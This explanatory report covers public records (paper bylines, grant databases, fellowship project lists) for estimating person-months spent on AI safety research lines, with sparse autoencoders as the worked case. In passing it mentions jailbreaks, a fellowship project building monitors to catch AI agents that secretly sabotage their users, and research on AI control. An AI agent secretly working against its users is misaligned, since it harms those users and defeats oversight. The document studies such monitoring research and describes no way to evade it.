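# Public data sources for attributing AI safety researcher effort to specific research lines

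## What it takes to say who worked on which method, and for how long

AI safety research is technical work meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. It consists of many research lines, which are bodies of work that share a method or an aim. Attributing effort to a research line means working out how much working time people have put into it. Funders and research managers want such figures when a line disappoints, because a weak result after three person-years of work calls for a different response from a weak result after three hundred. Sparse autoencoders, a tool for reading the internal states of language models, are a good test case. They became popular from 2023 on, and in 2025 several teams published results that cast doubt on them. No public register lists how many person-years had gone into them by then, so anyone who wants the figure has to assemble it from records kept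 for other purposes.

### The rise and partial fall of sparse autoencoders

A language model turns text into lists of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. People cannot interpret these lists directly, because a single entry (a neuron) responds to unrelated things. *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, a 2023 announcement by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes a neuron that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few "features" from a much larger set. In a common version, training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term is the error between the activations x and their reconstruction x̂, and the second penalises the feature values z, which pushes most of them to zero. Researchers hope that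 each remaining feature stands for one thing a person can name. In 2023 Anthropic split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences and legal language, and said the next main obstacle was "engineering rather than science". A year later it reported millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Strengthening the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge made the model describe itself as the bridge. The company hoped that such features would help to monitor models for deception or to remove dangerous knowledge, but said it had not yet shown that they could improve safety.

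Doubts about sparse autoencoders (SAEs) came from tests of their usefulness. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested them with probes, simple classifiers that look for a concept in a model's activations. On 113 datasets, they compared choosing from both SAE-based and ordinary probes with choosing from ordinary probes alone. Under normal conditions, the SAE probe was selected on 14 datasets, and adding the SAE option slightly lowered average performance. It also brought no meaningful gain when data were scarce, classes were imbalanced or labels were wrong, where the researchers had expected SAEs to help. At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful requests behind unfamiliar jailbreaks (wordings designed to get round a model's safeguards). Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, and SAE probes were distinctly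 worse. The team cut back its own SAE research and speculated that the interpretability community was "somewhat over invested" in the method, but their post doesn't quantify that effort.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, defend SAEs by pointing out that the failed tests all start from a concept the researcher has already named. They argue that SAEs are good at finding concepts nobody thought to look for, such as what it is about a headline that predicts clicks. This fits the 2025 evidence fairly well; even the Google DeepMind team found SAEs useful for spotting accidental patterns in its own data. The defence is less effective against a later result. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, fixed parts of the SAE at or near random values and found that these versions scored almost as well as fully trained ones (0.87 against 0.90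 on interpretability, 0.73 against 0.72 on targeted edits to the model). If the usual scores are similar for learned and largely random features, they are poor evidence of discovery. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) for June still called SAEs "a valuable tool" for studying safety-relevant behaviour, while conceding that a short transcript can yield thousands to millions of feature activations to interpret. Because work on the method has never stopped, anyone counting the effort "before the doubts" has to choose a cut-off date.

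### A person, a method and a span of time

Attributing research effort requires knowing who did the work, which method they worked on, and for how long. Scientific papers are good sources for the first two. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) lists 24 authors, marks five as core contributors, names the method in the first line, and gives a publication date of 4 October 2023. Its byline does not show how long anyone worked on it.

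The same byline can represent very different amounts of work, measured here in person-months (one person working full time for a month). If the five core contributors worked full time for six months and the other 19 authors spent a week each, the paper took about 34 person-months. If the five worked full time for a year and the other 19 spent half their time on it over the same year, it took 174, about five times as much. Both scenarios are invented, but the byline doesn't rule out either.

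### Headcount and full-time equivalent

Statisticians who measure national research spending have long faced this problem. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the international standard for statistics on research and development, recommends two measures. The headcount is the number of people who contributed to research in a given period. The full-time equivalent (FTE) is the hours people actually spent on research, divided by the hours a full-time worker conventionally works in that period, usually a calendar year. Both are needed because counting only people whose main job is research underestimates the effort, while counting everyone who does any research overestimates it.

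The manual applies the ratio to all of a person's research. For a single research line, the numerator must include only hours spent on that line. The imaginary team below has working patterns taken from the manual's examples.

| Person | Work on SAEs during the year | FTE | Person-months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff researcher | Full time, all year | 1.00 | 12.0 |
| Engineer | Full-time employee, 30% of the time on SAEs | 0.30 | 3.6 |
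| Research fellow | Full time, January to June only | 0.50 | 6.0 |
| Part-time assistant | Employed at 40%, with 60% of that on SAEs, January to June only | 0.12 | 1.4 |
| Total | Headcount of 4 | 1.92 | 23.0 |

Timesheets give the same total, which is the number of full-timers plus everyone else's hours divided by a standard working year. With a year of 1,800 hours, that is 1 + 1,656/1,800 = 1.92. The four people therefore amount to slightly less than two full-time workers, and treating the headcount as person-years would overstate their effort by about a factor of two. The headcount also depends on the date. The manual's preferred method is to count people on a fixed day, and on 31 December this team has two members.

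Some of the manual's other conventions also apply directly to AI safety. No one may count for more than one FTE in a year. Unless somebody matches the names, a researcher who appears in a grant record, on a fellowship page and in an author list for the same six months will count as eighteen person-months. Headcounts have the same problem when they add up the staff of several organisations, because anyone who works for two of them is counted twice. The manual also counts doctoral students as researchers and classifies people by the tasks they perform, whatever their title, so an engineer who writes the training code for SAEs belongs in the total.

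The manual advises checking whether people who spend less than 0.1 FTE a year on research (about 20 working days) contribute enough to be included. That is sensible for a national survey, but applied to a single research line it could exclude people who do research all year and spend only two weeks on SAEs. Twenty such people, at 0.05 FTE each, add up to a full person-year.

### Where a research line begins and ends

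Even if researchers kept perfect timesheets, someone would still have to decide which research lines to record the time against. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual map of the field, sorts papers, posts and people into some 70 "agendas", which correspond roughly to research lines. The review's *Methodology* page describes an agenda as spanning papers and organisations "in a messy many-to-many relation". Work may be grouped into an agenda because it shares a similar method or aim, or just because certain people work with each other.

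Overlaps between agendas are easy to find. The researcher Alex Cloud appears under unlearning (removing knowledge from a trained model), emergent misalignment (the tendency of narrow bad training to produce broadly bad behaviour) and inoculation prompting (asking for mild misbehaviour during training so that it does not spread). *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI paper, is listed under both emergent misalignment and work on the character of models. Crediting each of Cloud's agendas with a full year of his time would count one person-year as three. There are two ways to handle this. One is to divide the year between the agendas, which keeps the total right but makes the split a guess. The other is to count the whole year under each agenda and treat every figure as an upper limit, but then the figures can't be added together.

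Any measure of effort on SAEs depends on how the term is defined. Peng and colleagues use it loosely enough to include transcoders, close relatives that predict a later layer's output from an earlier layer instead of reconstructing the same one, so a count using their definition will be larger. The measure also depends on which kinds of work are included. Kantamneni and colleagues ran their main tests on SAEs that other groups had already trained, and spent months finding out whether the method was useful. That is surely effort spent on SAEs, though it did nothing to build them. An auditor who spends an afternoon looking through SAE features before a model's release is harder to classify. Smith and colleagues separated research from use when they stepped back from "fundamental SAE research" but kept SAEs as a tool. A count can include only people who develop and test the method, or everyone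 who uses it. Either boundary works if it is stated, but a figure with no stated boundary cannot be compared with any other.

The boundaries between research lines also change from year to year. The Arb Research review changed its top-level division from "control" and "understanding" to "black-box" and "white-box" between its 2024 and 2025 editions, and it split and merged agendas at lower levels. A line that seems to have doubled in size may only have merged with another.

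### What a good record looks like

American universities come closest to recording who worked on which method, and for how long. UMETRICS, a programme run by the University of Michigan institute IRIS, links university payrolls to research grants. Its 2024 release covers 45 universities, 580,000 awards and wages to about 985,000 employees (IRIS 2024). The data come directly from the universities' payroll and grant management systems. They show who was paid from which grant in each pay period, according to *Women are credited less in science than men*, a study that uses them. Earlier researchers compared such payroll records by hand with the effort reports that lead investigators send to funders, and found the payroll records more detailed and more complete. IRIS's *2025 year in review* (2026) lists four new member universities.

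*The ripple effects of funding on researchers and output*, another study that uses UMETRICS, notes that payroll records identify trainees and staff who never appear as authors. In a slide presentation about AI research, IRIS (2024) put the ratio at roughly 22 grant employees for every author. This suggests that bylines can leave out much of the labour, but multiplying SAE author lists by 22 would be a mistake, since a grant employee may be an administrator or may have worked on something else.

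But UMETRICS alone could not answer the question about SAEs, because it has no field for the subject of the work. *A Linked Data Mosaic for Policy-Relevant Research on Science and Innovation* describes how researchers who wanted to compare fields of study had to match the payroll data to a national survey of new doctorates. IRIS supplies links to the abstracts of federal awards, which help, but an abstract describes what the applicants planned to do, sometimes years before they did it. The data on time are also less exact than they look. *Science, interrupted*, which used the 2019 release, reports that the employee files show when an award paid someone but not the wage, so pay can't be used to divide a month between two grants.

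AI safety appears to have no counterpart to UMETRICS. UMETRICS itself would miss much of the SAE work, because Anthropic and Google DeepMind are companies and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Kantamneni and Engels worked, is not among its 45 universities. The closest thing to a register is the Arb Research review, which draws only on public information and took about two hours per entry. It estimates FTEs for many agendas, including 10 to 50 for unlearning, 5 to 50 for control (methods for getting safe work out of a model that may be untrustworthy), and 10 to 100 for monitoring models' written reasoning. These ranges fairly reflect what outsiders know, but they are too wide to settle whether a field has over-invested in anything.

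### Four tests for a source

Since no single record will do, each partial one needs the same examination, and four tests are enough for the purpose.

Coverage is the share of the people who did the work who could appear in the record. UMETRICS has good coverage by the standards of the subject, since the 72 campuses in the *Ripple effects* study account for 41% of federally funded academic research and development. It still misses researchers whom no grant pays. In the *Linked Data Mosaic* study, only 36% of the new doctorates from participating universities matched a payroll record, although failed matches explain some of the shortfall. Gaps in coverage lower estimates unevenly, because a record that omits companies will make a research line look small if companies do much of its work.

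A record's precision about method depends on how closely its categories match the research line. For work on sparse autoencoders, the category "machine learning" is useless and "interpretability" is not much better, since a person on an interpretability team may spend the year on probes. A project title containing "sparse autoencoder" is about the best public evidence available.

Measuring how long someone worked on a method requires a start date, an end date and the share of the working week they spent on it. Most records give only one date. A publication date marks the end of a project but doesn't show how long it took. A contract period does show the length, but the person may also have done other work in those months.

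Delay is the time between the work and its appearance in the record. Universities send data to IRIS twice a year, and the June 2024 release stopped at December 2023. Papers can lag further. Peng and colleagues circulated their argument in June 2025, but it appeared in the proceedings of a 2026 conference, so dating work by proceedings will place some of it a year late. This is a serious error for SAEs, because work done before the doubts arose would be counted as done after them.

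The table below applies the three facts to the main public sources on AI safety research, with UMETRICS for comparison.

| Source | Person | Method | Span of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author lists of papers | Yes, authors only | Yes, usually precise | No, only a publication date |
| Grant records | Often, the named recipient | Sometimes, in the grant's description | Often for stipends, seldom for grants to organisations |
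| Fellowship project lists | Usually | Usually, from the project title | Yes, from the programme's dates |
| Company announcements and staff lists | Sometimes | Broadly, by team | Seldom, mostly the date of a change |
| Job postings | No, only a vacancy | Sometimes, in the duties | No, only a posting date |
| Code repositories | Partly, by account name | Yes, where the software serves one method | Partly, dates of activity without hours |
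| Field-wide headcounts | No, only totals | Broadly, by category | A year or a single date |
| UMETRICS (US universities) | Yes, everyone a grant pays | No, only through linked award abstracts | Yes, by pay period |

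## Grant records of safety funders

Philanthropic grants pay for much of the AI safety research done outside companies. Four funders publish grant lists detailed enough to help estimate research time: Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and Manifund. The most detailed entries name a person, a method and a period of work, but nearly all of these are for small stipends. Entries for the large grants, which make up most of the money, usually give only an organisation and a sum, so estimating working time from them takes guesswork.

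### What a grant entry contains

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest of the four. Its old list of AI grants, Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, has columns for title, organisation, focus area, amount and date. It has no column for the period of work, and a focus area is much broader than a research line. The useful details were on the pages for individual grants, which might name the lead researcher, the subject and the number of years in a sentence or two. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, the funder wrote these pages for most grants from 2012 to mid-2025, so they cover the rise of SAEs and the first doubts about them. Newer entries are in a separate database for each fund, and some combine several similar grants.

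The LTFF made small grants, many of them to individuals, from 2017 until its managers decided in 2026 to close it. EA Funds, the group of charitable funds it belongs to, keeps a public database that lists each grant's fund, project summary, grantee and amount. The database has no field for the length of a grant, but the summary often begins with it, as in "6-month stipend". The fund also published payout reports for some periods, in which its managers explain why they made grants and occasionally describe what a grantee went on to produce.

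The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grant rounds for the investor Jaan Tallinn. Each entry in its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) gives an organisation, an amount, the charity that receives the money and a purpose. The purpose is nearly always "General support", so the organisation may spend the money on any of its work. A few entries name a researcher, such as $258,000 for work led by John Wentworth, but none gives a start or end date. The column for the receiving charity can also mislead. Wentworth's money goes through Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the web forum LessWrong, so someone searching by recipient could mistake him for a member of its staff.

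Manifund is a website where people post funding applications in public. It also gives budgets to regrantors, who make grants on their own judgement. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists the regrantor, project, amount and month of each grant, and the applications can be far more detailed than anything the other funders publish. Thaman clearly described several pages of planned SAE experiments in *Exploring feature interactions in transformer LLMs through sparse autoencoders*, asked for $15,000 and raised $8,500. Most of the money was for computing, with whatever remained as "a modest salary", and the proposal has no timetable, so it doesn't show how many months Thaman spent on SAEs.

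### How much the four funders gave in 2025

Manifund also keeps a table of AI safety funders, compiled from public information. The totals and counts below come from that table, and the averages are calculated from them.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Number of grants | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | 232 | $1.8 million |
| SFF | $35 million | 88 | $400,000 |
| Manifund | $6 million | 144 | $42,000 |
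| LTFF | $1.2 million | 20 | $60,000 |

Many numbers in Manifund's table are best guesses. Manifund estimated Coefficient Giving's total by adding up entries in the funder's public databases. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $351 million, up from $168 million in 2024. The two totals don't contradict each other, because the funder's figure covers technical safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (mostly training and recruitment), while the databases also include other kinds of AI work. The figure for the LTFF is also Manifund's.

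According to its official figures, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $34.33 million and expected to distribute $34.92 million. But about $9.7 million of the recommended sum consists of matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if the organisation raises money elsewhere. Some of the rest is unrelated to AI, including $1.5 million for SecureDNA, a biosecurity project. Manifund's regranting programme, which is only part of its $6 million, made 146 grants worth $2.0 million from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, a period labelled 2025 on the website.

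Three other donors, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic and AISTOF, gave roughly $105 million between them in 2025, according to Manifund's figures. The amounts for Macroscopic and AISTOF are estimates, and the table has no grant count for any of the three.

None of these totals measures the research done in 2025, because a commitment counts in full when the funder makes it, even if it pays for several years of work. Coefficient Giving recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025, but the amount of research under way could not have grown twelvefold that month.

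Coefficient Giving supplied about nine tenths of the four funders' money, mostly in grants large enough to pay for teams, so most of the funding is hard to attribute to individual researchers. The LTFF and Manifund supplied less than 2%, but their records most often show what one person did for a known number of months.

### Stipends with a stated length

For a stipend with a stated length, person-months equal the number of people times the number of months times the share of full-time work, regardless of the amount paid. *May 2023 to March 2024*, an LTFF payout report (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024), describes a six-month stipend of $40,000 to Logan Smith, an independent researcher. If Smith worked full time, that is six person-months. The fund had been paying Smith at this rate for two years, which comes to $160,000 and, on the same assumption, 24 person-months.

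Some entries state the number of full-time equivalents (FTE). An earlier LTFF report, *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), lists a "4 month stipend for 3 FTE" to build a forecasting website, Manifold Markets, which comes to 12 person-months. A grant to Alignment Ecosystem Development, which maintains websites for the safety field, paid for 1.25 FTE over a year, or 15 person-months. Neither grant was for safety research, but the same calculation would work for grants that were.

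Part-payments are trickier because the same months can be counted twice. The LTFF gave the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy $100,000 to cover half her stipend for two years, while the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a safety research organisation, paid the other half. She can have worked at most 24 person-months, 12 of them paid for by the LTFF, but counting two years from the LTFF's entry and another two from MIRI's accounts would give 48. Top-ups are a more extreme case. In 2022 the fund gave Alexander Turner, who studies how AI systems come to seek power, a $31,500 supplement to a 12-month fellowship at another institution, which raised his income but added no working time.

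A shortcut is to divide the grant amount by a typical salary. The table shows the results for five grants whose length is known.

| Recipient | Amount | Person-months paid for | Cost of a person-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph Bloom | $25,000 | 6 | $50,000 |
| Logan Smith | $40,000 | 6 | $80,000 |
| Vanessa Kosoy | $100,000 | 12 | $100,000 |
| Manifold Markets, three people | $200,000 | 12 | $200,000 |
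| Alexander Turner | $220,000 | 12 | $220,000 |

Turner's grant was a later one for a full year's stipend, which the fund had approved but not yet paid when it published the report. Bloom's came from two Manifund regrantors in July 2023. It paid for six months of independent research, during which he released SAELens, a software library for SAE work (Manifund, 2026). Bloom's grant cost less than a quarter as much per person-year as Turner's. Part of the difference comes from policy. Oliver Habryka, the LTFF manager who evaluated Turner's grant, started from industry pay minus 30%, while other funders and applicants started from much lower sums.

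Grants of the same size can also fund very different work. The LTFF paid Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid $40,000, the same as Smith's half-yearly stipend, for work on steering language models by adding to their activations. Zhang and colleagues explain that the pair had already finished the main research and written it up online. The grant let them work with outside writers to turn it into academic papers. Converting the grant at a flat rate of $80,000 a year would wrongly count it as six months of research.

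### Grants to organisations

Most grants to organisations have no stated number of people, so the count has to start from the money after all. With a grant of G dollars over T years, and a full cost of c dollars to employ one person for a year, the estimate is:

FTE = G / (T × c)

The cost c includes salary, taxes, benefits, office space and any computing that the grant covers. It almost never appears in the record, so any estimate that depends on c should be calculated with both a low and a high value.

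EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, is a good example because its grant has a stated length and purpose. Open Philanthropy recommended $2,642,273 over four years to support Nora Belrose's interpretability research and let her hire other researchers. That is about $660,600 a year, enough for 4.4 full-time equivalents at $150,000 per person per year, or 2.6 at $250,000. Over the whole grant, the totals are 17.6 and 10.6 person-years.

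The grant may not have lasted four years. An EleutherAI leader recalled it in an online discussion as $2.6 million over three years. On that schedule the team would have been larger, at 5.9 or 3.5 FTE, but the total person-years would be the same, because the same money buys the same amount of work. The grant's length therefore matters only for estimating how much of the work was done before a cut-off date.

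A bigger uncertainty is how much of the work concerned SAEs. The grant was for interpretability in general, and the EleutherAI leader remembered discussing both SAEs and other methods with the funder. If the team spent a quarter of its time on SAEs and each person cost $250,000 a year, the grant paid for 2.6 person-years of SAE work. If the share was three quarters and the annual cost $150,000, the grant paid for 13.2 person-years. That fivefold range is poor, even though this is one of the better documented institutional grants.

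Many grants also pay for work other than research. Open Philanthropy recommended $737,000 over two years for a group under Atticus Geiger to do interpretability research, write open course materials and run a mentoring programme. At the same two rates, that would pay for 2.9 to 4.9 person-years, an unknown share of them spent teaching. FAR.AI, a larger research nonprofit, received a three-year grant of $28,675,000 in September 2025. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*, a copy of the funder's record, lists a bigger technical team, internships, fellowships and a governance team. Dividing the grant by the cost of a researcher would therefore overstate the number of researchers, because much of the money would go to staff who run fellowships or write about policy.

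General support is even harder to attribute to specific research lines, because the recipient chooses the projects. This is true of the largest recent grant, the $160 million that Coefficient Giving approved in 2026 for Resolution, a new organisation under Geoffrey Irving that works on several areas of alignment research (making AI systems act as people intend). Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that $108 million is firm and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. The money pays for staff, at salaries well above nonprofit norms, and for a great deal of computing. The firm part also includes a small budget for grants to other groups. The announcement does not give the grant's duration, the number of staff or the split between spending on staff and computing.

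An estimate therefore depends almost entirely on assumptions. If the whole $160 million arrives and is spent on staff at $250,000 per person-year, it pays for 640 person-years. If only the firm part arrives, half of it is spent on computing, and a person-year costs $500,000, it pays for 108. Dividing either figure among Resolution's research lines would require further assumptions. For grants like this one, a list of the organisation's staff and papers is a better starting point than the grant amount.

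### Titles that hide the method

Grant titles, like the award abstracts linked to UMETRICS, describe plans, which can change. Logan Smith received a $40,000 stipend, officially "to create language model (LM) tools to aid alignment research". Yet Zhang and colleagues credit Smith's team with using sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find "highly interpretable directions in language models". They add that the fund had also supported Hoagy Cunningham, the first author of the resulting paper, for the same work. Searching grant titles for "sparse autoencoder" would miss Smith's stipend, even though the report's main author, Linchuan Zhang, counted work on SAEs among the most important interpretability research of 2023, while claiming no expertise in the field.

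Smith may have spent part of those two years on the promised tools, so counting all 24 months as SAE work would probably overstate the effort. A careful count would treat 24 months as the maximum and use the paper's history to find a likelier figure.

Smith's later stipends are much easier to use. Longterm Wiki's entry for *6 month salary for further pursuing sparse autoencoders for automatic feature finding* has the method and length in its title and lists the recipient's name. Another stipend, "6 month stipend for SAE-circuits", is for work that traces how features influence one another. If both entries are right, they add 12 person-months with hardly any guesswork.

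Longterm Wiki is a website that copies records from funders' databases, and its software marks some of them as confirmed. It confirmed the "automatic feature finding" grant with 95% confidence because the name and amount matched a row in the fund's data, but that row was for a different grant, "SAE-circuits". A matching name and amount are weak evidence when the same person receives $40,000 every six months. The site is useful for finding grants, but anyone counting them should check each title, date and amount in the funder's own database. The same applies to the *EA Grants Database*, which merges several funders' lists. Early users reported entries that looked like parsing errors and months of missing Coefficient Giving grants, and its creator fixed both problems.

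Grant records often omit the research method even when everything else is clear. A copied LTFF entry in Longterm Wiki (2026) records a six-month stipend for Sviatoslav Chalnev to work on mechanistic interpretability and related software. Another, in Longterm Wiki's *Year-long stipend to work as the primary maintainer of TransformerLens* (2026), records $90,000 for Bryce Meyer. If the fund's database confirms these entries, the stipends represent six and 12 person-months. Those months count as interpretability work, but assigning any of them to SAEs would be a guess, because mechanistic interpretability is much broader than SAEs and TransformerLens is a general tool for examining language models.

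Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2023) records a grant of $116,072, awarded in September 2023, for Sam Marks to work as a postdoctoral researcher in David Bau's laboratory. The entry gives the person, the field and the starting point, but not the research method or an end date. The grant would cover 12 person-months if it lasted one year, or 24 at half the annual rate if it lasted two. One year seems more likely for an American university once benefits and overheads are included, but the entry doesn't confirm it. The laboratory also received $562,128 over two years from November 2022 and $1,095,017 over two years in 2024, so those grants may have paid for some of Marks's time instead.

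Changes in a funder's priorities also make trends misleading. Zhang and colleagues announced a stricter standard for mechanistic interpretability grants because other funders and employers had become interested in the field. They also believed that Anthropic had hired some of the independent SAE researchers the LTFF had supported. If the LTFF's lists show fewer SAE stipends after 2023, the researchers may have moved to company jobs, which grant records don't cover.

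### What the lists leave out

In the LTFF report for January 2022 to April 2023, Bergal and colleagues state that 52 grantees asked the fund not to report their grants publicly. Those grants were worth $1.41 million, about 12% of the $12.16 million the fund paid out in the period. In the following 11 months, 13 grantees with $529,819 in grants made the same request, and another 25, with $790,251, asked the fund to leave out their names. Together, these two groups received about a quarter of the $5.36 million paid out.

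Omitting a grantee's name loses less information than omitting the whole grant. An anonymous entry can still show the grant's subject and its length, which can be converted to person-months. But nobody can match the entry to a byline or a fellowship page, so nobody can tell whether those months are already counted under the person's name. If the grant is omitted, only its share of the total remains. At Smith's rate of $80,000 a year, the $1.41 million would have paid for about 18 person-years and the $529,819 for about seven.

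Only a small part of that is likely to be SAE work, because the figures cover everything the fund supported, including research on biological weapons risks, where there are stronger reasons for secrecy. In the later report, Zhang wrote that he thought anonymity was originally meant for sensitive personal situations and dangerous information. But he suspected that some grantees now ask for it because a public funding source "can be annoying", and an interpretability researcher could easily feel that way.

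Coefficient Giving's gap is harder to measure because it says its databases contain the "vast majority" of its grants but gives no figure for the rest. It withholds a grant when publication could endanger the recipient or make the work much less effective, particularly in politically sensitive places. Ordinary interpretability research seldom fits that description, so the missing grants probably matter more for counts of policy work. For the Transformative AI Fund, the LTFF's successor, EA Funds plans to leave private grants out of the database but include them in regular reports of totals. Subtracting the listed grants from the reported total will then show how much money went to private grants.

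Other grants are published, but late. Coefficient Giving usually publishes an entry within a few months, though it may wait for the grantee's own announcement. When grants had separate pages, a backlog could also delay publication, according to Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages*. LTFF payout reports took longer. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues (2021) described their own report, *July 2021*, as "substantially delayed". The report that starts with grants from January 2022 gives the fund's reserves as of 3 July 2023, so its oldest grants waited at least 18 months for a write-up. EA Funds set up its database partly because the reports were so slow, and aimed to add grants soon after paying them. These delays now largely don't affect counts of SAE work up to 2025, but a count for 2026 would still be missing grants.

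### The same money in two lists

Funders give money to one another, so the same dollar may appear in more than one funder's grant records. Bergal and colleagues put Open Philanthropy's share of the LTFF's funding at about 45% in 2022. If that share held throughout the period their report covers, about $5.5 million of the $12.16 million the LTFF paid out would appear twice, once as Open Philanthropy's grants to the LTFF and again as the LTFF's grants to others. Tallinn, whose money the SFF distributes, gave the LTFF $675,000 in 2021. Manifund warns of similar overlaps in its table of funders, though it doesn't expect them to change the overall picture.

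The closure of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) creates another overlap between grant records. According to the fund's *Closing the LTFF*, up to three quarters of its remaining balance will go out mainly through Lightcone Commons, a new joint funding round, and the rest will help start the Transformative AI Fund. In the joint round, several donors may split the cost of one project, so one researcher's stipend could appear in the records of the LTFF, Lightcone Commons and another donor.

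Analysts can avoid this double counting by leaving out transfers between funders and counting money only when it reaches the people who do the work. They should likewise subtract Resolution's budget for grants to other groups from its total before dividing the remainder by the cost of a researcher. Otherwise, the recipients' time will count under both organisations. Mergers cause a similar problem. Timaeus, a research group that received SFF and Open Philanthropy grants under its own name, later merged into Resolution, so its staff may appear under either name depending on the date.

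When several funders support one team, their grants can be added together because each pays for different hours of work. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) among the organisation's supporters. Attaching FAR.AI's whole staff to each of these grants would count the same people three times. Matching pledges also make the total uncertain. The SFF recommended $919,000 for FAR.AI, of which $719,000 was a pledge of 25 cents for every outside dollar. To collect the full pledge, FAR.AI had to raise nearly $2.9 million elsewhere by the end of September 2026. Only $200,000 of the SFF's recommendation is certain until someone confirms that it did.

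Rows in Manifund's grant list also need to be grouped by project, because Manifund counts each regrantor's contribution as a separate grant. AI Digest, which makes interactive explanations of AI, appears in seven rows, with money from four people. Two other rows, from August and September 2025, each show $10,000 for "3 months full-time contributing software to Inspect", a package for testing AI models. These are probably two payments for the same three months of work, so converting each row to working time separately would count six months.

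Author affiliations can also lead to double counting. The SAE paper that came out of Smith and Cunningham's work has five authors, three of whom gave EleutherAI as their affiliation. EleutherAI offers this affiliation to volunteers on projects it organises. An estimate that assigned the three authors' time to EleutherAI's $2.6 million grant and then added the LTFF stipends would count at least some of it twice. In June 2022 the LTFF gave $316,000 to SERI MATS, an eight-week programme that pairs new researchers with mentors. Counting participants' time under both that grant and the programme's own list of projects would also count it twice.

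## Project lists of research fellowships

MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, formerly SERI MATS) is the largest of many fellowships that bring new researchers into AI safety. Its own lists name the participants, often next to the title of the project they worked on. Members of a cohort start and finish at about the same time, so a single entry can identify the person, the method and the period of work. Grant records provide all three only for some stipends, and the LTFF's record of its grant to SERI MATS names no participants.

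### From cohort to project list

A fellowship admits a group of people for a fixed period and pairs each with one or more mentors, usually established researchers. According to MATS's *Summer 2026* page for applicants, the main phase lasts 10 to 12 weeks at 40 hours a week. Fellows settle on a project with their mentor, write a research plan halfway through and present their work at a closing symposium. They can then apply for a funded extension of six to 12 months, which starts about two weeks later. MATS has recently accepted roughly 80% of extension applicants.

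After its August 2025 symposium, MATS (2025) published a list of 71 posters with the title, fellows, mentor, research track and a short abstract for each. Fellows write these entries at the end of the fellowship, so they describe work people did, whereas a grant title describes a plan. For example, Simon Storf and Rich Barton-Cooper worked on monitors to catch AI agents that secretly work against their users. They write in their abstract that they began with examples of sabotage and then switched to synthetic data.

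Other programmes, such as SPAR (the Supervised Program for Alignment Research), publish less. SPAR is a remote, part-time programme run by the training organisation Kairos. Its autumn 2025 round lasted from 15 September to 20 December (SPAR, 2025). The SPAR showcase page lists projects by title and mentor, but not by how much work they took. According to an earlier SPAR page for mentors, one project could take between 5 and 100 hours a week in total, which is between 0.4 and 7.5 person-months over 13 weeks.

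AI Safety Camp (2025) lists every member of each team, usually with the project lead first, along with a summary and the outputs. It gives the months of the camp, January to April, but not the hours worked. Some of its projects aren't technical research; one team of five worked on expanding PauseAI, a campaign group. According to Larkin (2026), in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, LASR Labs in London has small teams take a project from first idea to publication in 13 weeks. A team of four would therefore put in one person-year. Anthropic refers readers to its Alignment Science Blog for its fellows' projects, where the entries are research write-ups. One is on subliminal learning, in which a model passes on a trait, such as a fondness for owls, through unrelated number sequences. The write-ups describe methods precisely but, like papers, don't show how long the fellows worked.

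| Programme | What the project list shows | Working time |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | Fellows, mentor, title, track, abstract | 40 hours a week for 10 to 12 weeks, plus any extension |
| SPAR | Title and mentor | 5 to 20 hours a week for about three months |
| AI Safety Camp | Team members, summary, outputs | January to April, hours not listed |
| LASR Labs | Papers by small teams | Full time for 13 weeks |
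| Anthropic Fellows | Research write-ups | Publication dates only |

### One poster in person-months

The only poster from summer 2025 with "sparse autoencoders" in its title is *Towards Data-Centric Interpretability with Sparse Autoencoders*, by Lily Sun and Nick Jiang. Their mentor was Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind. Sun and Jiang tried sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on four kinds of text analysis, including comparing datasets and clustering texts. This tests what SAEs are good for, so it counts as SAE work under either a narrow or a broad definition.

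According to the call for applications by MATS (2025), the programme ran from 16 June to 22 August, which is ten working weeks. Two people working for ten weeks is 20 person-weeks, so the main phase comes to 4.6 person-months at an average of 4.33 (52/12) weeks per month. The table adjusts that figure one step at a time.

| Step | Calculation | Person-months so far |
|---|---|---|
| Main phase | 2 people × 10 weeks ÷ 4.33 | 4.6 |
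| Subtract a week each for choosing a project | 2 × 9 weeks ÷ 4.33 | 4.2 |
| Add two hours a week from the mentor | 20 hours ÷ 173 hours in a month | 4.3 |
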